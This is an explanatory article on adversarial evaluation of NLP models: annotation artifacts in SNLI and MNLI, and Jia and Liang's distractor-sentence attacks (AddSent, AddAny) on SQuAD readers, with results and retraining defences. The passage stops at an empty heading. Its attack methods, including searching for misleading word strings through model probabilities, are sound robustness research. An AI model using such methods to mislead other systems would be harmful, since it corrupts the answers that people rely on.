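# Distractor sentences and human-in-the-loop adversarial data collection in NLP

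## The tasks, the scores and what counts as a shortcut

Natural language processing (NLP) is the part of computer science that deals with programs for human language. By 2017 the best programs were approaching human scores on some standard reading tests, but some researchers doubted that the programs understood what they read. To test this, they built inputs that people handled correctly but the programs did not. At first they used software to add *distractor sentences* to reading passages. A distractor sentence resembles an answer to the question but leaves the correct answer unchanged. Later they paid people to write questions and statements meant to fool a live model, and kept the ones that the model got wrong and other people got right. Researchers call this *adversarial data collection*, and the live model the *model in the loop*.

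The answers to two questions depend on how the ordinary tests worked: whether the failures showed that models relied on superficial patterns, and whether training on the new examples made models more robust, meaning less likely to fail on inputs unlike their training data.

### Two tasks

In *extractive question answering*, a model answers a question by selecting a span of words from a given passage. The Stanford Question Answering Dataset (*SQuAD*; Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) contains 107,785 questions on paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles. One paragraph describes precipitation as a product of condensed water vapor that "falls under gravity". The correct answer to the question "What causes precipitation to fall?" is "gravity". A reader has to find the phrase and work out that "under" here means "because of" rather than "below".

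Crowdworkers, people who do small paid jobs through a website, wrote the questions. They had about four minutes per paragraph to write up to five questions and highlight the shortest span that answered each. Rajpurkar and colleagues asked them to use their own words and switched off copy and paste, presumably because a question that repeats the passage is easy to answer by matching words.

In *natural language inference* (NLI), a model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither (*neutral*). In one example from the Stanford NLI dataset (SNLI), the premise is "A man inspects the uniform of a figure in some East Asian country", the hypothesis is "The man is sleeping", and the label is contradiction.

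For *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015), Bowman, Angeli and colleagues collected the 570,152 sentence pairs of SNLI from about 2,500 crowdworkers. Each worker saw the caption of a photograph, without the photograph, and wrote three new captions, one definitely true, one that might be true and one definitely false. The original caption became the premise and the new ones became hypotheses. For "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave "There are animals outdoors" as a true caption, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" as a possible one and "The pets are sitting on a couch" as a false one. Four more workers then labelled about a tenth of the pairs, and in 98% of those at least three of the five labels, including the original, agreed. The labels are therefore mostly sound, though SNLI has other problems.

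Captions describe a narrow range of scenes, so Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, built a successor, MNLI. It has 433,000 pairs, with premises from ten genres of American English, including fiction, telephone calls and government reports. The training data covers five of these genres. The test data has a *matched* part from those five and a *mismatched* part from the other five. As before, writers produced one true sentence, one that might be true and one false sentence for each premise.

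### Exact match and F1

The score for NLI is accuracy, the share of examples the model labels correctly. The three labels are about equally common, so guessing gets roughly a third right.

SQuAD has two scores, and both ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". *Exact match* is the percentage of predicted spans that are identical to a reference answer. *F1* gives partial credit for overlapping words. It treats the prediction and the reference as unordered bags of words and combines precision (the share of predicted words that occur in the reference) with recall (the share of reference words that occur in the prediction).

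F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the reference answer is "Denver Broncos" and the model selects "Broncos". The selected word is in the reference, so precision is 1, but it is only one of the two reference words, so recall is 0.5. F1 is then 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5, or 0.67, while exact match is 0. If a question has several reference answers, the scorer keeps the highest F1 among them, and it averages the results over all questions. F1 measures word overlap, which usually but not always accompanies a correct answer. "Denver" alone would also score 0.67, even though it names a city rather than a football team.

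### Training and test data from one source

Rajpurkar and colleagues randomly assigned 80% of their articles to training, 10% to development and 10% to testing. Bowman and colleagues set aside 10,000 pairs for testing and ensured that no caption occurred in more than one part of the dataset. The test passages and premises are therefore new to the model. But the same pool of workers wrote the training and test examples, under the same instructions and with the same incentive to finish quickly.

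From 2018, developers usually trained models for these tasks in two stages. They pre-trained a network on a large body of unlabelled text, then *fine-tuned* it on labelled examples of one task. For *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) pre-trained a network on books and Wikipedia by hiding words and training it to restore them. To fine-tune it on SQuAD, they added only two vectors, S for the start of an answer and E for its end. The network turns each word i of the passage into a vector T_i. A span from word i to word j has the score S·T_i + E·T_j, and the highest-scoring span is the prediction. Fine-tuning adjusts S, E and every other weight in the network until correct spans tend to score highest, but it does not constrain which cues in the text the network uses to score them. It took about 30 minutes on one of Google's cloud processors.

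Four models recur in the experiments:

- BiDAF, from Seo, Kembhavi and colleagues (2016), in *Bi-Directional Attention Flow for Machine Comprehension*, predates this recipe and matches passage words to question words in both directions.
- BERT is the network that Devlin and colleagues pre-trained on hidden words; it reached 93.2 F1 on SQuAD in 2018.
- RoBERTa, from Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *RoBERTa*, is BERT with more thorough pre-training.
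- ELECTRA, from Clark, Luong and colleagues (2020), in *ELECTRA*, learns in pre-training to spot words that a smaller network has swapped in.

Training of this kind strengthens whatever predicts the answer. If the writers' habits put a pattern into the training set, they also put it into the test set, so a model that uses the pattern scores well on both. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, point out that superficial cues are enough for a good average F1 if they work on most questions. For example, one question about the precipitation paragraph asks where water droplets collide with ice crystals, and the answer is "within a cloud". A program could find the sentence that shares the most words with the question, pick out the phrase that names a place, and be right without understanding weather. The simple statistical model that Rajpurkar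 and colleagues built from word overlap and grammatical features chose the right sentence 79.3% of the time, but its F1 was only 51.0, so those features were often not enough to pick the exact span.

### Shortcuts and annotation artifacts

A *shortcut* is a pattern that predicts the right answer in one dataset without the skill the task is meant to test. The field still has no agreed formal definition, according to *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026). In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) describe shortcuts as correlations in the training data that may not hold at test time, without mentioning a skill. An *annotation artifact* is a regularity that a dataset's writers left in it by habit and that a model can use as a shortcut.

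The simplest way to look for artifacts in NLI is to remove the premise. Whether "The man is sleeping" contradicts a premise should depend on the premise, so a model that is given only hypotheses, called a *hypothesis-only baseline*, should do little better than guessing. Two papers reported results from such models. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta et al., 2018) used fastText, a simple classifier that works from single words and pairs of neighbouring words. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky et al., 2018) used a neural network that processes the whole sentence in order.

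| Accuracy from the hypothesis alone (%) | Most common label | Gururangan and colleagues | Poliak and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SNLI | 34.3 | 67.0 | 69.0 |
| MNLI, matched | about 35 | 53.9 | 55.5 |
| MNLI, mismatched | about 35 | 52.3 | 55.2 |

The neural network scored only two or three points higher than the word counter, which suggests that most of the cues are in individual words. The mismatched genres were barely harder than the matched ones, so the cues seem to come more from the writing task, which was the same for every genre, than from the subject matter.

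To find the words, Gururangan and colleagues ranked them by pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often a word and a label occur together than they would by chance:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ]

Poliak and colleagues used a simpler quantity, the fraction of a word's occurrences that fall under a given label. In their SNLI counts, "Nobody" occurred 52 times, always in a contradiction, and "sleeping" occurred 108 times, 88% of them in contradictions. "Sleeping" is probably common in contradictions because most captions describe somebody doing something, so a writer can easily contradict nearly any of them by saying that the person is asleep. "Cat" also signals contradiction, probably because so many of the photographs show dogs.

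Entailed hypotheses tend to use vaguer words than their premises, such as "animal" for a dog, "instrument" for a guitar or "at least" for an exact number. Neutral ones add a detail that the premise leaves open, with words like "tall", "sad" or "because". They are also longer, with a median of nine words, while 60% of entailed hypotheses have seven or fewer. Some of this probably comes from the instructions, whose worked example has "animals" and "outdoors" in the true sentence and a purpose ("to catch a stick") in the possible one. No single word is very frequent, so the 67% comes from many small habits combined.

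A model can succeed on partial input without using a shortcut. In one of the ten datasets that Poliak and colleagues tested, the hypotheses included statements such as "Experts were sentient" (true) and "The campaign was sentient" (false). Their model got both right without a premise, because the nouns alone determine the answer. That is closer to knowledge of the world than to an artifact, even if it bypasses the inference the task was supposed to involve.

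The same ambiguity arises again with recent models. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave language models the answer choices of exam questions without the questions. GPT-5 still got 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions. They also examined written reasoning from three other models. It was sometimes shallow (a model picked one choice because it was the "messiest" number), but more often it recalled facts, ruled out false options or tried to reconstruct the missing question. When a model reconstructed a question and then answered correctly, the reconstruction matched the real question 83% of the time on ARC. As Balepur and colleagues acknowledge, written reasoning is not conclusive evidence of how a model reaches an answer.

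A high hypothesis-only score also doesn't show how a model behaves when it is given the premise too. Gururangan and colleagues divided the SNLI test set into an easy part, which fastText classified correctly, and a hard part, which it got wrong. They then tested three models that used both premise and hypothesis. The best scored 93.4% on the easy part and 72.7% on the hard part. They concluded that such models rely heavily on artifacts, which seems a little strong, since 72.7% is more than twice the score expected from guessing.

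Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this more directly. They took 300 SNLI pairs that a model without full understanding of the premise had labelled correctly, then rewrote each premise so that the correct label changed, leaving the hypothesis as it was. A RoBERTa model fine-tuned on ordinary SNLI gave the new label in about 73% of cases, which shows that it was using the premise. This fell to 42% when the label changed from neutral to entailment. In contrast, *Don't Learn, Ground* (2025) paired SNLI hypotheses with uninformative premises and found that RoBERTa scored below chance on the hard hypotheses, 23.3 points lower than on the easy ones. The two results are compatible if the model uses the premise when it is informative and otherwise relies on the habits of the people who wrote the hypotheses.

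A low hypothesis-only score also doesn't rule out shortcuts. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) describes a modified SNLI with one code word in each premise and another in each hypothesis, which together give away the label. Neither code word predicts the label alone, but a model that sees both can score 100% without understanding a sentence. Dataset builders still run the check. *SEA-NLI* (2026), on a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, reports hypothesis-only scores of 21% to 29%, below the 33.3% of random guessing. It concludes that the data resists *simple* artifacts, and the claim has to be limited in this way because the check can't detect shortcuts that depend on both sentences.

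### SQuAD in 2017

Jia and Liang studied SQuAD a year before the hypothesis-only papers appeared. The dataset was then one year old, and the best system scored 84.7 F1, 6.5 points below the human score of 91.2.

The human score was less reliable than it looked. Rajpurkar and colleagues had first put it at 86.8 by scoring one worker's answer against the others'. Most mismatches were about where an answer should begin or end, such as "monsoon trough" versus "movement of the monsoon trough". *NewsQA* (2016), a paper on a rival dataset, gives 80.7 using a different method, and by that measure the best system had already scored higher than people.

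The machine's score of 84.7 was even harder to interpret. A system could earn it by understanding most paragraphs, or perhaps by being very good at finding the sentence most like the question and taking a phrase of the right type from it. The two kinds of system would often give the same answers on SQuAD's own test questions, so telling them apart required paragraphs in which the sentence most like the question did not contain the answer.

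## Distractor sentences added to reading passages

Jia and Liang made such paragraphs by adding one sentence to the end of existing SQuAD paragraphs. According to one paragraph, Peyton Manning became the oldest quarterback to play in a Super Bowl, the championship game of American football, at 39, breaking the record of John Elway, who won Super Bowl XXXIII at 38. The question is "What is the name of the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII?" An ensemble of BiDAF models (several trained copies that pool their predictions) correctly answered "John Elway". After Jia and Liang added the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV", the ensemble answered "Jeff Dean".

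A careful reader has no reason to make the same switch, because the new sentence is about a different man and a different game, and 37 is a jersey number rather than an age. But the sentence shares "quarterback" and "Bowl" with the question, has numbers close to the right ones, and contains a person's name, which is enough to mislead a program that relies on such matches.

### Adversarial accuracy

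In the ordinary test, each example in a test set D consists of a paragraph p, a question q and a correct answer a. If v is the F1 score of the answer that a model f gives, the standard accuracy is the average of v over the test set:

Acc(f) = (1/|D|) × Σ v((p, q, a), f)

Jia and Liang define an *adversary* A as a function that takes an example, and optionally the model as well, and returns an altered example (p′, q′, a′). The *adversarial accuracy* is the model's average score on the altered examples:

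Adv(f) = (1/|D|) × Σ v(A(p, q, a, f), f)

In the Super Bowl example, v falls from 1 to 0 because "Jeff Dean" and "John Elway" have no word in common. Since A can take f as an input, two models may get different alterations of the same paragraph. An adversary can also try several alterations and return the most damaging one, in which case a model gets credit for a question only if it withstands all of them.

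The score means little unless the adversary meets two conditions. The altered example must be *valid*, meaning that a person would still judge a′ to be the correct answer to q′ given p′. Otherwise an adversary could delete the answer from the paragraph. The altered example must also be close to the original, or the adversary could swap in a much harder question about something else, and the lower score wouldn't show whether the model had mastered the original questions. Jia and Liang don't define "close" precisely, but their adversaries only add some text s to the end of the paragraph, turning (p, q, a) into (p + s, q, a). The altered example is then fairly easy to accept as close, and it is valid as long as s doesn't contradict the correct answer.

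"Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems" (Jia and Liang, 2017) describes the choice to put the distractor sentence at the end of the paragraph as somewhat arbitrary. A distractor at the beginning would sit where readers expect the topic sentence, and one in the middle could separate a pronoun from the name it refers to.

### Overstability and oversensitivity

The idea of an adversarial example came from image recognition. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that a change people can hardly perceive can make a network misclassify an image. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) gives a fast way to compute such a change η:

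η = ε × sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

J is the network's error on an image x whose correct label is y, and θ is the network's weights. The gradient ∇ₓ J gives the direction in which changing each pixel would raise the error. The method shifts every pixel in that direction by the same tiny amount ε. In their talk on the SQuAD experiments, Jia and Liang showed the best-known result, a photograph that a network labelled a panda with 58% confidence. After the change, the network labelled it a gibbon with 99% confidence. Such a network is *oversensitive* because its answer changes even though the meaning of the input does not.

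This method is hard to apply to text. Almost any small change to an image leaves its content intact, but changing one word can completely alter a sentence's meaning. The closest equivalent is a paraphrase, such as "decreased" for "declined", but programs couldn't paraphrase reliably in 2017. Jia and Liang also noted that a sentence has few paraphrases to try, and that a paragraph doesn't always contain a plausible wrong answer for the model to switch to.

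So they exploited the opposite weakness, *overstability*, which is a model's failure to change its answer or detect a difference when an edit has changed the meaning of the text. Their example is a pair of sentences that differ in only two words, "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880" and "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881". An overstable model treats both as answers to a question about where Tesla moved in 1880, although only the first could answer it.

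The term can be confusing because the model changes its answer when the correct answer has stayed the same, which looks like oversensitivity. But the edit that matters is the one that turns a sentence that would answer the question into one that does not. The model does not respond to that edit, so it treats the distractor sentence as if it answered the question.

A model can be both too sensitive to irrelevant changes and too insensitive to many relevant ones. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) showed this for image networks in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*. *Robust Reading Comprehension with Linguistic Constraints via Posterior Regularization* (2019) describes the same combination in reading comprehension and tries to correct both faults together. Programs that grade essays have both faults too. In *AES Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive* (2021),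 adding as few as three tokens (words or pieces of words) raised or lowered the score of about 99% of essays.

Making a model less sensitive to irrelevant changes can make it more likely to miss relevant ones. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) found that defences against imperceptible changes made image classifiers less accurate when a small change turned the image into something else. Their results are about images, but they are a reason not to treat "robustness" as a single quantity.

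### AddSent

Jia and Liang's main adversary, AddSent, generates a distractor sentence in four steps. Their example starts with the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

1. *Change the question.* A program replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms from WordNet, a dictionary database. It replaces names and numbers with the nearest word of the same part of speech in GloVe, a set of vectors that places words with similar uses close together. "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign", which gives "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?"
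2. *Invent an answer.* The program assigns the correct answer to one of 26 types, such as person, and looks up the fake answer that Jia and Liang chose by hand for that type. Here the correct answer is a proper noun that the software did not recognise as a named entity, and the fake answer for that type is "Central Park".
3. *Turn the two into a statement.* About 50 handwritten rules rearrange the grammar of the question. One of them converts "what/which [noun phrase] [verb phrase]?" into "The [noun phrase] of [answer] [verb phrase]". The result is "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
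4. *Repair and check.* Five crowdworkers each edit the sentence independently. Three others then discard any version that is ungrammatical or that contradicts the correct answer.

The fourth step matters because the rules often generate ungrammatical sentences. For the question "What city did Tesla move to in 1880?", whose answer is Prague, the third step produced "Tadakatsu moved the city of Chicago to in 1881." Workers turned this into "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881" and into variants such as "Tadakatsu moved to Chicago in 1881".

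Up to five approved sentences remain for each question. AddSent tries each one on the model under test and keeps the one that leads to the worst answer. If the first step finds no word to change, or if the workers approve nothing, AddSent returns the original example, which is scored as usual. The published results therefore include some questions with no distractor, and probably slightly understate how much distractors lower scores when they are present.

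The first step is meant to guarantee validity. If at least one important word differs from the question, the new sentence should be about something else. Because one changed word should be enough, the new sentence keeps most of the question's other words, often more of them than the sentence that contains the answer.

### One sentence at random, or any ten words

AddSent needs the model's answers to at most five altered paragraphs. Jia and Liang also built AddOneSent, which needs no access to the model. It picks one of the approved sentences at random and adds the same one for every model tested. Its success depends entirely on the guess that models are overstable.

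AddAny, by contrast, uses far more access to the model and ignores grammar. It searches for any sequence of ten words that makes the model answer incorrectly. The search starts with ten words drawn at random from the thousand most frequent in English, for example "heavy industry art countries applied design theory even medical process". It then visits the ten positions in random order. At each position, it tries 20 random common words and every word of the question, and keeps the word that worsens the model's answer most. It does this for up to six rounds. If three rounds have not produced a completely wrong answer, it starts four more random sequences and works on all five in parallel.

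To compare candidate words, the search uses the probabilities that the model assigns to possible answers. It computes the F1 score that the model would get on average if it drew its answer at random from those probabilities:

expected F1 = Σ P(b) × F1(b, a)

The sum runs over every possible answer b. If a model gives "Prague" a probability of 0.7 and a completely wrong answer 0.3, the expected F1 is 0.7. A new word that shifts the probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4 lowers it to 0.6, although the model's top answer is still "Prague". If the search used only the top answer, most changes would seem to have no effect, and the search would have no basis for choosing among them.

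For a ten-word question, AddAny tries up to 30 candidates for each position and 300 in each round, so the full search can take about 5,400 queries. In the Tesla example, the search ended with "what 30 city 1880 what move city city medical move", and the BiDAF ensemble answered "medical". AddAny still needs less access to the network than the attacks on images do, because it doesn't use gradients.

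AddAny can place words from the question wherever they most mislead a model, which is an obvious way to fool one that matches words. To test how much the attack depends on this, Jia and Liang ran a variant, AddCommon, that can use only common words. For the same question, AddCommon produced "finally back would move york hotel through then immediately later", and the ensemble answered "york hotel".

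Other AddCommon failures are harder to explain. One question was which act sets the term for judging whether a member of the Scottish Parliament is sane. The search added ten unrelated words, beginning "english our programs industry religion", and the ensemble's answer changed from the correct act to the British Nationality Act 1981, which was already in the paragraph. The added words contained neither answer and had no meaning that the model could have confused with another sentence's, so this failure seems closer to oversensitivity than to overstability.

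### Results on sixteen models

Jia and Liang developed the adversaries on four systems: the single-model and ensemble versions of two neural networks, BiDAF and Match-LSTM. They used SQuAD's development set because the test set was not public, and they randomly sampled 1,000 questions from it because AddAny was too slow to run on more. The table gives the average over the four systems.

| Adversary | Text added | What it needs from the model | Average F1 |
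| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Nothing | Nothing | 75.7 |
| AddCommon | Ten common words | Answer probabilities, up to thousands of times per question | 46.1 |
| AddOneSent | One approved sentence, at random | Nothing | 43.4 |
| AddSent | The worst of up to five approved sentences | Its answer to each | 31.3 |
| AddAny | Ten words, common or from the question | Answer probabilities, up to thousands of times per question | 6.7 |

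AddOneSent, which adds a single sentence chosen without any knowledge of the model, lowered these systems' scores by more than 30 points. AddSent, which uses whichever of up to five versions hurts the model most, lowered them by about 12 points more, so most of the drop under AddSent doesn't depend on picking the sentence to suit the model.

AddAny and AddCommon run the same search, except that AddAny can also use words from the question. Access to those words lowered the average score from 46.1 to 6.7. The BiDAF ensemble, the best of the four models on ordinary questions, fell to 2.7 under AddAny. This is strong evidence that the models relied heavily on word overlap with the question when choosing answers, but weaker evidence about reading in general, because real paragraphs don't end in strings like "what move city city".

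Jia and Liang also ran AddSent on twelve published models that they had not used during development, in case they had unintentionally designed the test around the weaknesses of the models they had used. Each of the twelve lost at least 27 points. Across all sixteen models, the average score fell from 75.4 to 36.4 with AddSent and to about 47 with AddOneSent.

Models' scores on the original SQuAD questions were a poor guide to their scores under AddSent. ReasoNet's ensemble had the highest original score, 81.1, but scored 39.4 under AddSent. The single-model version of Mnemonic Reader scored 78.5 on the original questions and 46.6 under AddSent, the highest AddSent score of the sixteen models. Jia and Liang suggest that one of its layers, which relates distant parts of the paragraph to each other, helps it gather all the evidence for the correct answer, though they did not test this. Combining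 several copies of BiDAF raised its original score from 75.5 to 80.0 but did not help under AddSent, where the ensemble scored 34.2 and the single model 34.3.

### Transfer between models

Szegedy and colleagues had found that a change designed to mislead one image network can also mislead another trained on different data. Jia and Liang tested whether this holds for text by giving each of the four main systems the examples that AddSent and AddAny had produced against the other three. The average results differed greatly between the two adversaries.

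| Adversary | F1 of the system it targeted | F1 of the other three systems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AddSent | 31.3 | 36.1 |
| AddAny | 6.7 | 51.0 |

The AddSent examples transferred well between systems. A sentence chosen to mislead one system was also harder for the others than a random approved sentence, with which they scored 43.4. This suggests that the systems shared a weakness.

AddAny mostly found word sequences that worked on one particular system. The sequences transferred better between closely related models, and examples made for the BiDAF ensemble brought the single BiDAF model down to 25.0. In the other transfer tests, scores were between 44.9 and 60.9, well below the ordinary scores but far above the single digits that AddAny achieved on most of its targets. Part of the damage from a string of question words is therefore general, and the rest comes from querying one network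 thousands of times.

### Were the altered paragraphs fair to people?

If people made the same mistakes as the models, the examples would be invalid and the low scores would not show a weakness in the models. To check this, Jia and Liang showed the original and altered paragraphs to crowdworkers, who copied the answer from the text. Three people answered each version. Jia and Liang used the majority answer, or picked one at random if all three disagreed.

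People scored 92.6 F1 on the original paragraphs, 79.5 under AddSent and 89.2 under AddOneSent. Much of the 13.1-point fall under AddSent probably comes from how AddSent computes a score. It takes the worst result from up to five versions of the same paragraph, and a different group of people answered each version. People make occasional mistakes whatever they are reading, so with more groups, it is more likely that at least one will make a mistake.

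A rough calculation shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a group gets 7% of questions wrong, about what the original score implies, and distractor sentences have no influence on people. If five groups answer a question and only the worst answer counts, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.93⁵, or about 30%. The real loss was smaller, presumably because many questions had fewer than five approved versions and different groups tend to get the same hard questions wrong. But slips alone could account for the whole 13 points.

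Unlike a person, a trained model gives the same answer every time it receives the same paragraph, so an error on one of five versions is due to that version's wording. AddOneSent is the fairer measure for people because it uses one version per question. On that test, people lost only 3.4 points, and the best of the sixteen models scored 56.0, about 33 points below them.

Jia and Liang also looked at questions that people answered correctly at first but incorrectly after a distractor was added. Only 27.3% of these wrong answers came from the added sentence, compared with 96.6% for the models. The distractors occasionally misled people, but most of these human errors had some other cause.

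Jia and Liang also read 100 randomly chosen AddSent examples on which the BiDAF ensemble had failed. In one, the added sentence could count as an answer to the question, because the program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic", which means nearly the same thing. Seven had minor grammatical errors, as in "The Alaskan Archipelago are made up almost entirely of hamsters." None was hard to understand. With a sample of 100, the true rate of invalid examples could still be a few percent, but that would explain very little of a 39-point fall.

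The evidence of validity is weaker for AddAny. Its search needs too many responses to run against people, so Jia and Liang never measured human scores on it. They did read 100 of its examples and found none that contradicted the correct answer, as one would expect, since a meaningless string of words can't offer evidence for anything.

The hamster example shows a limit of the method. The added sentences are valid because they don't answer the question, but few Wikipedia paragraphs end with a false statement about a previously unmentioned subject. A critic could accept the results above and still doubt that the models would fail so often on ordinary text. *Building Robust Natural Language Processing Systems* (Jia, 2020) partly answers this objection by arguing that distractors occur naturally when a system has enough text to choose from. A search engine that answers questions from the web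 has to select the right page from all the others, some of which will closely resemble the question without answering it.

### Later models

Jia repeated the test on five models that came out after the original experiments. The strongest, an ensemble of BERT models, scored 91.5 on the original questions, 70.7 under AddOneSent and 61.1 under AddSent. It was within about a point of the human score on the original paragraphs, but more than 18 points below the human score on each kind of altered paragraph. Jia stresses how far the newer models still were from people. But BERT lost 30 points under AddSent, compared with 46 for the BiDAF ensemble, without any training on distractors, so better pre-training seems to have improved robustness somewhat as well as accuracy. SAN, a single model from 2018, did not show the same improvement. It beat the Mnemonic Reader by six points on the original questions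 but tied with it under AddSent, at 46.6.

Researchers still use the AddSent examples. In *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness*, Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh (2026) fine-tuned ELECTRA-base (110 million parameters) on SQuAD in the usual way. Its answers were exact matches on 85.5% of ordinary questions and 68.9% of AddSent questions. A smaller version with 14 million parameters fell from 78.2% to 54.0%. These drops of 17 and 24 points are not directly comparable with the earlier ones because they measure exact match rather than F1. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh also count more than 3,000 examples, whereas Jia and Liang sampled 1,000 questions, so they seem to average over all versions of a paragraph instead of taking the worst.

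Newer systems often retrieve documents and pass them to a general language model, which makes natural distractors a practical concern. *Sieve and Sage* (2026) reports an experiment that used added passages instead of added sentences. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, adversarial passages reduced one language model's accuracy from 35.1% to 24.6%. Passages that conflicted with the correct answer reduced it to 22.8%. Jia and Liang's rules would have excluded those passages, because they could reasonably mislead a reader who trusts the documents. The starting accuracy is low for a language model in 2026, so the size of the effect may be different for the strongest models.

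Jia traces part of the original problem to SQuAD. Every SQuAD question has an answer in its paragraph, so a model in training never has to decide whether a sentence answers the question, only which span seems most related to it. Often only a few spans are of the right type, and picking the best of them is much easier than checking that the text supports it. On this account, different training data might teach models to reject spans that seem related to the question but don't answer it. Jia and Liang tried the most direct version of this remedy by adding distractor sentences to the training set.

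## Whether models learned to ignore distractors

Jia and Liang could not afford to have crowdworkers repair a distractor sentence for every SQuAD training question, so they used the raw output of their rules, including ungrammatical sentences. They trained one BiDAF model from scratch on the original training set plus these altered examples, and another on the original set alone. The extra examples raised the F1 score under AddSent from 34.8 to 70.4 and lowered the score on ordinary questions from 75.8 to 75.1.

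Jia and Liang then changed two details of the test to create AddSentMod. It uses a different list of fake answers, so the fake answer to a question about a person is "Charles Babbage" instead of "Jeff Dean". It also puts the distractor at the start of the paragraph instead of the end. Neither change should matter to a model that can tell whether a sentence answers a question. But the retrained model scored only 39.2 on AddSentMod, barely better than the 34.3 scored by the model trained without distractors.

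In the altered training paragraphs, the last sentence never contained the correct answer, and the fake answers in the distractors came from a short fixed list. Jia and Liang suggest that the model had learned only to ignore the last sentence and reject the answers on that list.

Defences for image networks usually compute new adversarial examples against the network's current state at every training step. Jia and Liang noted that their adversary was too slow for this. They trained their model on a fixed set of distractors generated by a single procedure, and it learned patterns specific to that procedure.

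### Varying the position and the names

AddSentMod changes both the distractor's position and its names, so it can't show which cue the model relied on more. Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, tested the cues separately on a stronger descendant of BiDAF. They also built a more varied set of training examples, AddSentDiverse, which inserts the distractor at a random place in the paragraph and uses the correct answer to another SQuAD question of the same type as the fake answer. Random placement leaves the true answer about as likely to be in any given part of the paragraph as it was before the insertion, so a model can no longer use position to identify the distractor.

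Distractor examples made up 20% of the training data in both retraining conditions.

| F1 by training data | No distractor | Distractor last (AddSent) | Distractor first | Random position | First, new fake answers (AddSentMod) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SQuAD only | 84.7 | 42.5 | 41.5 | 40.5 | 42.0 |
| SQuAD and AddSent | 83.8 | 79.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 46.9 |
| SQuAD and AddSentDiverse | 83.5 | 77.0 | 77.5 | 76.0 | 77.1 |

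Moving the distractor to the front lowered the score of the model trained on AddSent by about 28 points, and changing the fake answers lowered it by another 5, so the model relied mainly on position to identify the distractor. Wang and Bansal also found that a model trained with the distractor always first scored 79.8 when the test distractor came first and 60.2 when it came last. The model trained on AddSentDiverse did about equally well on all four distractor tests.

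The model still scored 6.5 points lower under AddSent than on ordinary questions, partly because AddSent often swaps in an antonym and word vectors tend to place antonyms close together. Wang and Bansal gave the model two extra features for each word, which marked whether a synonym or an antonym of it occurred in the other text (the question or the paragraph). With these features and AddSentDiverse training, the model scored 78.9 under AddSent and 84.5 on ordinary questions. Without distractors in training, the features only raised the AddSent score from 42.5 to 44.6, probably because ordinary SQuAD questions rarely require a model to notice an antonym.

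Of the remaining errors, 64% were on questions the model also got wrong without a distractor. In another 33%, the model chose words from the distractor. Wang and Bansal found that some of those distractors were malformed and actually answered the question, so the model was not clearly at fault.

This is a large improvement, and more than Jia and Liang's experiment gave reason to expect. But every distractor in these tests came from AddSent's rules, so the model may have learned to reject altered copies of the question, which is a narrower skill than checking whether the text supports an answer.

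### Unanswerable questions and pre-trained models

Another remedy is to change the questions. In 2018 Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang released SQuAD 2.0, which adds more than 50,000 questions that look answerable but have no answer in the paragraph. A model trained on it has to learn when not to answer. This addresses the flaw Jia saw in the original SQuAD more directly than distractor sentences do.

But to handle an unanswerable question, a model only has to detect that the paragraph contains no answer. When there is a distractor, it has to choose the sentence with the answer over another that may share more words with the question. A good score on SQuAD 2.0 is therefore not evidence by itself that a model can ignore distractors.

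Other researchers borrowed a defence used for images and trained models with tiny, error-raising changes to their word vectors. *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training* (2019) found that this improved scores on ordinary questions but did not defend against AddSent or AddOneSent. KAR, a model that draws on WordNet, had the smallest drop in score in the paper's comparison, which agrees with Wang and Bansal's result for synonyms and antonyms. All the models compared were trained on the original SQuAD, so the comparison is not evidence about SQuAD 2.0.

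*Adversarial Training for Machine Reading Comprehension with Virtual Embeddings* (2021) reported somewhat more positive results. With RoBERTa, the same kind of training added about 5 points of F1 on the distractor tests, and a new variant added about one more. A modest gain is unsurprising, because training on tiny shifts in word vectors makes a model less oversensitive, whereas AddSent exploits overstability.

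Better architecture and pre-training helped unevenly. *QANet* (2018), a fast network trained partly on text machine-translated into another language and back, scored 84.6 on ordinary questions but only matched the older Mnemonic Reader on the distractor tests. Jia's BERT ensemble did much better than QANet on those tests without training on distractors, but Wang and Bansal's older kind of model, trained on varied distractors, beat the ensemble by almost 18 points under AddSent. The comparison is rough and favours Wang and Bansal's model, which was trained on the same kind of sentence used in the test.

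### Irrelevant sentences in school maths problems

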